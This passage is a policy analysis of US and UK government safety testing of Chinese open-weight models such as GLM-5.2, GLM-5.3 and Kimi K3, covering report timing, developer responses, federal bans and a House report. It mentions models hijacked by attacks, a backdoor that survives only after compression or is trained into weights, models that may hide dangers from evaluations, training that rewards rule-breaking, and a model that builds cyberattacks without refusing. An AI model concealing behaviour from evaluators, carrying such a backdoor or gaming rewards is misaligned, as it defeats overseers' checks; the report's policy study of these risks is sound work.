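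Researchers at ETH Zurich showed in 2024 that an attacker can build a model that behaves well at full precision and badly after a user compresses it. CAISI tested one version of GLM-5.2, so its results don't automatically apply to every compressed copy in use.

### Training, repair and release

Outsiders cannot tell from the finished weights how a model changed during training. CAISI can compare GLM-5.2 with GLM-5.3 and see that hacking ability rose sharply, but the two versions are more than two months apart. Z.ai could test as many versions in between as it liked, find out when the ability appeared and investigate which part of the training had produced it.

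That knowledge matters for fixing the model's behavior. Irregular warned that training may reinforce the habit of breaking rules if a developer rewards correct answers regardless of how the model reached them. The remedy is to change the reward, which Z.ai controls, so a government can only report the habit and hope that the next model is better.

Some of the most promising protections for open-weight models also have to be added early in development. In August 2025, researchers from EleutherAI, a nonprofit that studies language models, UK AISI and other institutions removed material related to biological threats from training data and trained models on the rest. The resulting models contained little knowledge of the subject, and adding it took long retraining. Ordinary refusals are much easier to remove. UK AISI helped develop the method but can't apply it to a model that somebody else has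 already trained.

Outsiders can retrain a model and publish the modified version. In February 2025 Perplexity, an American search company, retrained R1 to answer questions the original avoided, and published the result as R1 1776. A government could publish a version that refuses harmful requests more reliably or resists hijacking. This might help companies that want a safer model to host, but criminals would keep using the original.

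The developer also still makes the decision to release, as Z.ai did when it delayed GLM-5.3. UK AISI and CAISI had an unusual chance to influence the release of Kimi K3, because they published their results four days before Moonshot's deadline for releasing the weights. They could give Moonshot a reason to wait but could not force it to.

After release, a government can publish its test results, which most Chinese developers have neglected to do, but it can see little of how people use the model. The developer can't see how people use private copies either, but it has records from its own app and API, where the first signs of misuse may appear. The Future of Life Institute noted that Chinese law requires incident reporting, but the reports presumably go to Chinese authorities, so they would help CAISI only if Beijing shared them.

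### A developer without a safety team

Despite these gaps, a state institute may sometimes test a model better than its developer would. If a developer with no safety staff were made to test its model, it might just run a few public refusal benchmarks and pick the most flattering result. It would have no biologists to judge the answers, no experience of attacking models, and a commercial interest in finding no problems.

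A good institute would have specialists, secure facilities, results from dozens of other models and no product to sell. One team could serve many developers, which is cheaper than each hiring its own pathogen experts. The institute would be the better choice for measuring what a finished model can do and how dangerous it becomes without its refusals. CAISI's work on GLM-5.2 is already more informative than anything Z.ai had published about that model's safety.

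But this argument compares only the quality of the tests, and their timing matters too. Z.ai released GLM-5.2's weights on 16 June 2026. CAISI's report, dated three weeks later on 8 July, found that the model would build attacks for anyone who left out the criminal purpose. If two inexperienced engineers at Z.ai had discovered this in May, even with much weaker methods than CAISI's, the company could have trained the model further or delayed the release. The jobs that only a developer can do, such as testing unfinished versions, filtering the training data and postponing a release, don't all require a world-class safety team.

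The companies CAISI has been testing are also unlike the imagined developer. According to CAISI, Z.ai had revenue of $105 million in 2025, which had doubled every year since 2022, and the stock market valued it at $65 billion in July 2026. Training models is expensive, so not all of that revenue is available for safety work, but Z.ai can still afford a safety team more easily than CAISI can afford to do the work for every developer that lacks one.

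## Who can act on the results, and have they?

CAISI cannot make anyone act on its findings. Transformer reports that nobody in the federal government or at the leading American AI companies has a legal duty to heed them, and CAISI has even less influence over Chinese developers. The findings matter only if a developer, customer, hosting company or legislator decides to use them, and what they can do depends partly on how soon they get the results.

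### How soon the results arrive

| Model | First available | Report published | Days between |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | 20 January 2025 | 30 September 2025 | 253 |
| DeepSeek R1-0528 | 28 May 2025 | 30 September 2025 | 125 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 21 August 2025 | 30 September 2025 | 40 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 6 November 2025 | 12 December 2025 | 36 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 24 April 2026 | 1 May 2026 | 7 |
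| GLM-5.2 | 16 June 2026 | 17 July 2026 | 31 |
| Kimi K3 | 16 July 2026 | 23 July 2026 | 7 |
| GLM-5.3 | 14 August 2026 | 17 September 2026 | 34 |

CAISI has become much faster, but its two seven-day reports were narrow. The V4 Pro report covered capability and cost, and the Kimi K3 report covered only hacking. For GLM-5.2, CAISI also tested hijacking and refusals. It finished that assessment after 22 days and published it nine days later.

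Part of the wait for results comes from decisions about whether to publish them. National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross was among the officials who ordered the June pause in CAISI's public reports, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a reprint of a *Wall Street Journal* story. Analysts told the *Journal* that CAISI would probably share less with the public and other researchers if security agencies gained more control. Officials can still use unpublished findings, but companies choosing a model can't.

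Only the Kimi K3 report came out before the model's weights did. Moonshot had offered the model as a hosted service since 16 July, and UK AISI and CAISI published their results four days before it released the weights. Moonshot kept to its plan and, on Monday 27 July, published the weights, a technical report and the main software it had used for training (闫, 2026, *China reshapes global AI landscape with trillion-parameter open-weight models*). The two agencies had not asked for a delay, and they led their report with the finding that K3 was significantly worse at hacking than the best models, which if anything gave Moonshot a reason to go ahead.

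Most open-weight models get no government report. Paskov and colleagues counted 37 families released between January 2025 and April 2026, and CAISI's known evaluations cover five models from that period, all made by DeepSeek or Moonshot. Some of the 37 are American and fall outside the task of assessing foreign systems. But no known CAISI evaluation focuses mainly on one of Alibaba's Qwen models, although people have built more variants of Alibaba's models than of Google's and Meta's combined, according to March 2026 figures cited by 闫.

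CAISI has few resources to evaluate more models. Transformer puts its 2026 funding at about $15 million, made up of a $10 million appropriation and half of a two-year, $10 million loan from a federal technology fund. UK AISI has more than three times as many staff as CAISI. A bill before Congress, the AI Security and Innovation Act, would raise CAISI's funding to $20 million and write its duties into law. Another bill, which its sponsors have drafted but not introduced, would authorise $100 million.

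### Developers

American developers can learn of a weakness privately and fix it before the public hears of it. OpenAI has said that, within one business day, it fixed the flaws CAISI found in its agent. Transformer notes that OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities that UK AISI found, but none that CAISI found.

There is no public record of a similar exchange with a Chinese developer. CAISI based its GLM-5.2 report on its own tests and Z.ai's published results, neither of which required contact with the company. UK AISI and CAISI mention no contact with Moonshot in their report on K3.

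Chinese developers can still read what CAISI publishes, but CAISI keeps its hijacking test and biology questions private. Z.ai can learn from the report that automated attacks eventually succeeded against GLM-5.2, but it can't see those attacks or train its next model to resist them.

Z.ai did two things that might be responses to CAISI, the first of which concerns hijacking. Nine months after reporting that DeepSeek's models were easy to hijack, CAISI found that Z.ai's GLM-5.2 was probably harder to hijack than other open-weight models. Z.ai may have worked on the problem because of that report, but it also sells its models for use in agents, so it had a commercial reason to do so anyway. If the report had caused the improvement, one would expect DeepSeek, which CAISI had criticised, to improve first, but DeepSeek's V4 seems to have been among the models that GLM-5.2 beat.

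The second is Z.ai's two-week delay in releasing GLM-5.3's weights, announced four weeks after CAISI published its GLM-5.2 assessment. But Beijing had also been pressing developers. The Wire China (2026) reported in July that China's Commerce Ministry had called in Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limiting foreign access to their most advanced models, with a ban on public release among the options. *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026), published on 13 August, the day before Z.ai announced the delay, described an emerging policy under which basic models would stay free to release, the most advanced would face a security review, and the most sensitive would remain inside China. The ministry's meeting gave Z.ai a stronger reason to look careful than CAISI's report could.

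Some evidence also suggests that Z.ai did not act on CAISI's clearest finding, whatever else it changed during the delay. In July CAISI reported that GLM-5.2 never refused to build an attack when the request didn't mention a criminal purpose. Z.ai could understand this without secret test data. Yet when Irregular gave GLM-5.3 its 13 longer attacks, the new model refused none of them. The tests differ, and Z.ai may have decided that refusing would make the model less useful to security researchers.

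### Companies that use the models

CAISI's warnings have not stopped American companies from adopting Chinese models. *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* (Uren, 2026) reports that in August 2026, 60% of American traffic on OpenRouter, measured in tokens, went to open-weight models, most of them Chinese. That figure excludes companies' use of models they host privately. Adoption might have grown faster without the warnings, and OpenRouter's customers may care more about price than most AI users do.

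A House investigation looked closely at three companies that use Chinese models. Airbnb uses Qwen in customer support. Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, built its own coding model on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. DoorDash has approved several Chinese model families. Uren reports that all three choose models by performance, cost, speed and flexibility. American models can cost up to 30 times as much per token as Chinese ones through an API.

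DoorDash told the investigators that it treats everything that goes into or comes out of a model as untrusted, including any action the model proposes, and that it relies on several overlapping safeguards. This is a sensible defence against hijacking, because a hijacked agent still needs another system's approval to send out a password. It said it also compares the model files with a cryptographic fingerprint and accepts only secure file formats. Those checks guard against someone tampering with the download or hiding a program in it, but they wouldn't reveal a backdoor that the developer had trained into the weights, because the fingerprint would still match.

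Cursor told the investigators that it would explore phasing out Chinese models because of "geopolitical risk", according to Mint's *Chinese AI models powered SpaceX-owned Cursor*. SpaceX completed its purchase of Anysphere, Cursor's developer, in August and develops the Grok models with Cursor's help, so Cursor's parent company can now supply it with models. Neither Cursor nor DoorDash is known to have acted because of a CAISI result, and good security practice would explain DoorDash's precautions just as well.

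Reuters' *SpaceX's Cursor weighs phasing out Chinese AI models over geopolitical risk* reported in November that White House officials had discussed making American companies publicly disclose their use of Chinese models. Such a rule would discourage companies from using well-tested Chinese models as much as badly tested ones, unless it also required them to publish how the models had performed.

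### Hosting companies

Many businesses use Chinese models through an American host, which could put filters around a model for thousands of customers at once. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* explains that any company with servers, from Amazon and Microsoft to specialists such as Together AI and Fireworks, can offer the published weights, and that competition pushes the price towards the cost of computing. This leaves little money for safeguards, and customers annoyed by one host's filters can switch to a host that has none.

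NVIDIA offers GLM-5.2 on its developer site but warns that anyone building a product with it must do more testing for their own purpose. It lists the training data and how it was collected as undisclosed. NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, dismissed worries about Chinese models in the summer, telling Axios that excellent open-source models "should be used", as Just Security noted.

Some hosts may provide more protection, as Amazon perhaps did with its copy of R1, whose answers on Chinese politics were less distinctive than the original's. CAISI could find out how much each host provides, but its GLM-5.2 report covers only the weights, so it can't show customers which host is safest.

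### Government bans

When CAISI published the DeepSeek evaluation, Representative Darin LaHood told Axios that he hoped it would win support for the No DeepSeek on Government Devices Act. More than a year later, NDTV Profit's *US Bars China's DeepSeek From Federal Contracts, Orders Removal From Agency Systems* still described the act only as a bipartisan bill introduced in Congress. Congress did restrict DeepSeek on intelligence agencies' systems in late 2025, according to TechRadar's *DeepSeek AI tools banned from US government agency systems*.

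The executive branch has since done most of what the bill proposed. On 24 July 2026 the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) ordered civilian agencies to stop buying DeepSeek products and remove those they had, although CyberScoop's *DHS to ban DeepSeek from federal civilian agencies* dates the order to 26 June. The order, which became public only in October, also covers other companies' products built with DeepSeek's models (IBTimes UK, *US Orders DeepSeek Off Government Systems*, 2026). Many federal contractors must now check whether they have used any of these products and report what they find within three business days, according to Legal 500's *DeepSeek Ban Creates New Compliance And Reporting Obligations For Contractors* (2026).

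DHS mostly cited risks that CAISI had not tested for. It objected that DeepSeek's services collect personal data and send prompts to servers in China, and that researchers had found serious flaws in the iPhone app. It also warned that the models "may contain malware or other security vulnerabilities", according to Reuters' *US bans Chinese AI DeepSeek from civilian government agency IT systems* (2026). Its warning about inaccurate, biased or harmful output, mentioned in MeriTalk's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI Products*, came closest to CAISI's findings.

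Those reasons don't fit the whole order well. An American supplier that runs DeepSeek's weights on its own servers sends nothing to China, yet its product must be removed too. CAISI's hijacking results would have been a better argument for removing such products, because that weakness is in the weights. But the results would also have led DHS to ask about other developers' models, and DeepSeek is the only Chinese AI company named in the order.

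Officials acted without waiting for test results. The Pentagon's information systems agency began blocking DeepSeek on 28 January 2025, eight days after R1 came out. The Navy, NASA, the Commerce Department and several states also barred it from government devices. The CAISI evaluation may have helped to justify these bans afterwards, but it came too late to prompt the early ones.

### The House report of November 2026

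Two House committees published a joint report on Chinese open-weight models on 20 November 2026. They began in April by asking Anysphere and Airbnb how the companies chose their models and what contact they had with the Chinese suppliers (Jones, 2026, *House committees probe Cursor parent, Airbnb over Chinese AI*). DoorDash received a similar letter in July. According to the House Committee on Homeland Security, over seven months the committees collected documents and the companies' internal evaluation records, received classified briefings, consulted AI developers and security executives, and held closed roundtables with agencies and academics. The committees describe no model testing of their own, so they depended on tests done by others.

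The report contains the clearest example of legislators using a CAISI result. In the foreword, the chairmen cited NIST's finding that GLM-5.3 was the most cyber-capable open-weight model so far, along with Anthropic's tests of the same model. They concluded that the assumption of a six-month American lead no longer held in cybersecurity. They also cited recent break-ins at several South Korean financial institutions, where, according to public reports, the attacker used a Chinese hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model. Such an attacker has no reason to heed a public warning about the model, but a bank's security staff might act on one.

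In their fifth finding, the committees warned that Chinese models may behave differently "in ways ordinary evaluations may not detect". Uren found this part of the report "a bit handwavy", since any AI system may have security problems that are hard to detect. He is right about that, but CrowdStrike's work on R1 gives the finding some support, because an ordinary coding test would have missed the flaws that appeared when the prompt mentioned Tibet. CAISI can also test an American model more thoroughly, because the developer may provide unreleased versions and answer questions about them.

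The finding makes test results less important to the committees' own argument, because no result can clear a model that could pass an evaluation and still hide a danger. The committees accordingly recommended banning all Chinese-developed models from federal systems and contract work, and removing them from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure, according to Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems*. Such a rule would apply to GLM-5.2 even though CAISI found that it resisted hijacking fairly well.

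The committees also proposed a national programme to build American open-weight models, with public computing power and shared facilities for testing. Uren called the idea "great". The proposal might improve safety testing, but only American developers would get to use the facilities. It would help with Chinese models mainly by giving companies an alternative to them.

### Distillation and the missing channel for repairs

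The US government's relations with these developers got worse while CAISI was testing their models. On 8 September 2026 the National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the FBI accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, Z.ai and two other Chinese companies of "aggressive, malicious, and targeted distillation". Distillation means training one model on another's outputs. The agencies said the companies had extracted billions of tokens from American models since 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge, according to Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn*.

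The companies reportedly spread their requests across the American developers' own APIs, cloud providers, and resellers that hide who is asking. The agencies advised American developers to detect and block this traffic, change the responses that suspected distillers get, and share intelligence with one another. Their advice addressed the theft of capabilities and didn't propose any way to make the resulting models safer.

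All three Chinese developers that CAISI has evaluated are on the agencies' list. Z.ai is also on the Commerce Department's Entity List, which restricts exports of American technology to named companies, so CAISI might need legal clearance to send it unpublished technical details. CAISI also has reason to hesitate because its job includes helping American industry. If it gave Moonshot its best hijacking attacks, Moonshot could train its models to resist them and sell a more attractive rival to American products.

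There is a good argument for telling the developers anyway. Security researchers commonly report a flaw privately to the software's maker before they publish it, even if the maker is a foreign company they don't trust. Airbnb's customers would be safer if Alibaba repaired a weakness in Qwen, and CAISI could share an attack of this kind without explaining how to make a model more dangerous. The repair would reach only users who installed the next version, but a company that runs a model for its customers can install it fairly easily. CAISI would have to keep some attacks back to check whether the developer had fixed the general problem or only blocked the examples it was given.

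Before DHS can exclude a supplier under the 2018 law it used against DeepSeek, a federal council must notify the supplier, which normally has 30 days to respond and can later appeal to a court (Mondaq, *DNI Issues First FASCSA Exclusion And Removal Order Against Acronis AG*). DeepSeek therefore had a formal way to contest its exclusion from government systems, but no comparable way to ask CAISI about the attacks that worked on its models. It's unclear how much the lack of such a channel is due to hostility, because neither side has reported trying to set one up.

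### Does free testing discourage developers from doing their own?

A developer pays for safety testing partly to learn about its model and partly to reassure customers. If a government tests the model for free and publishes the results, the developer has less reason to pay for its own tests. GLM-5.2 is an example of how this could happen. Z.ai had not reported any hijacking results for the model when an American government agency announced that it was probably the hardest open-weight model to hijack. That announcement would reassure customers more than most advertisements, and Z.ai got it without paying for the tests.

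So far there is little sign that government testing has led developers to do less of their own. DeepSeek's January 2025 paper on R1 had no safety section, and CAISI didn't publish anything about the model until eight months later. Most of the 37 model families that Paskov and colleagues reviewed met none of the standards they proposed, and most of those families had no CAISI evaluation. Because governments test so few models, a developer can't count on getting a free report, and an unfavorable report would leave it worse off than having none. The incentive to skip testing might become stronger if governments tested every important release.

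Defenders of public testing can argue that bad results embarrass developers into doing better, but the evidence for this is weak. DeepSeek published safety results for R1 in *Nature* in September 2025, but this was before CAISI's report, so peer review is a more likely cause. The Future of Life Institute gave DeepSeek and Z.ai better grades that December, after CAISI's report, but the institute's own questionnaire and bad publicity could explain the improvement just as well.

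A month after CAISI noted gaps in Z.ai's reporting on GLM-5.2, the company's next model card included cyber scores but still nothing on agent security or safeguards. If CAISI's remarks had any influence, they led Z.ai to publish the scores that made its new model look powerful. Customers who choose models by performance, cost and speed give the company little reason to publish the rest.
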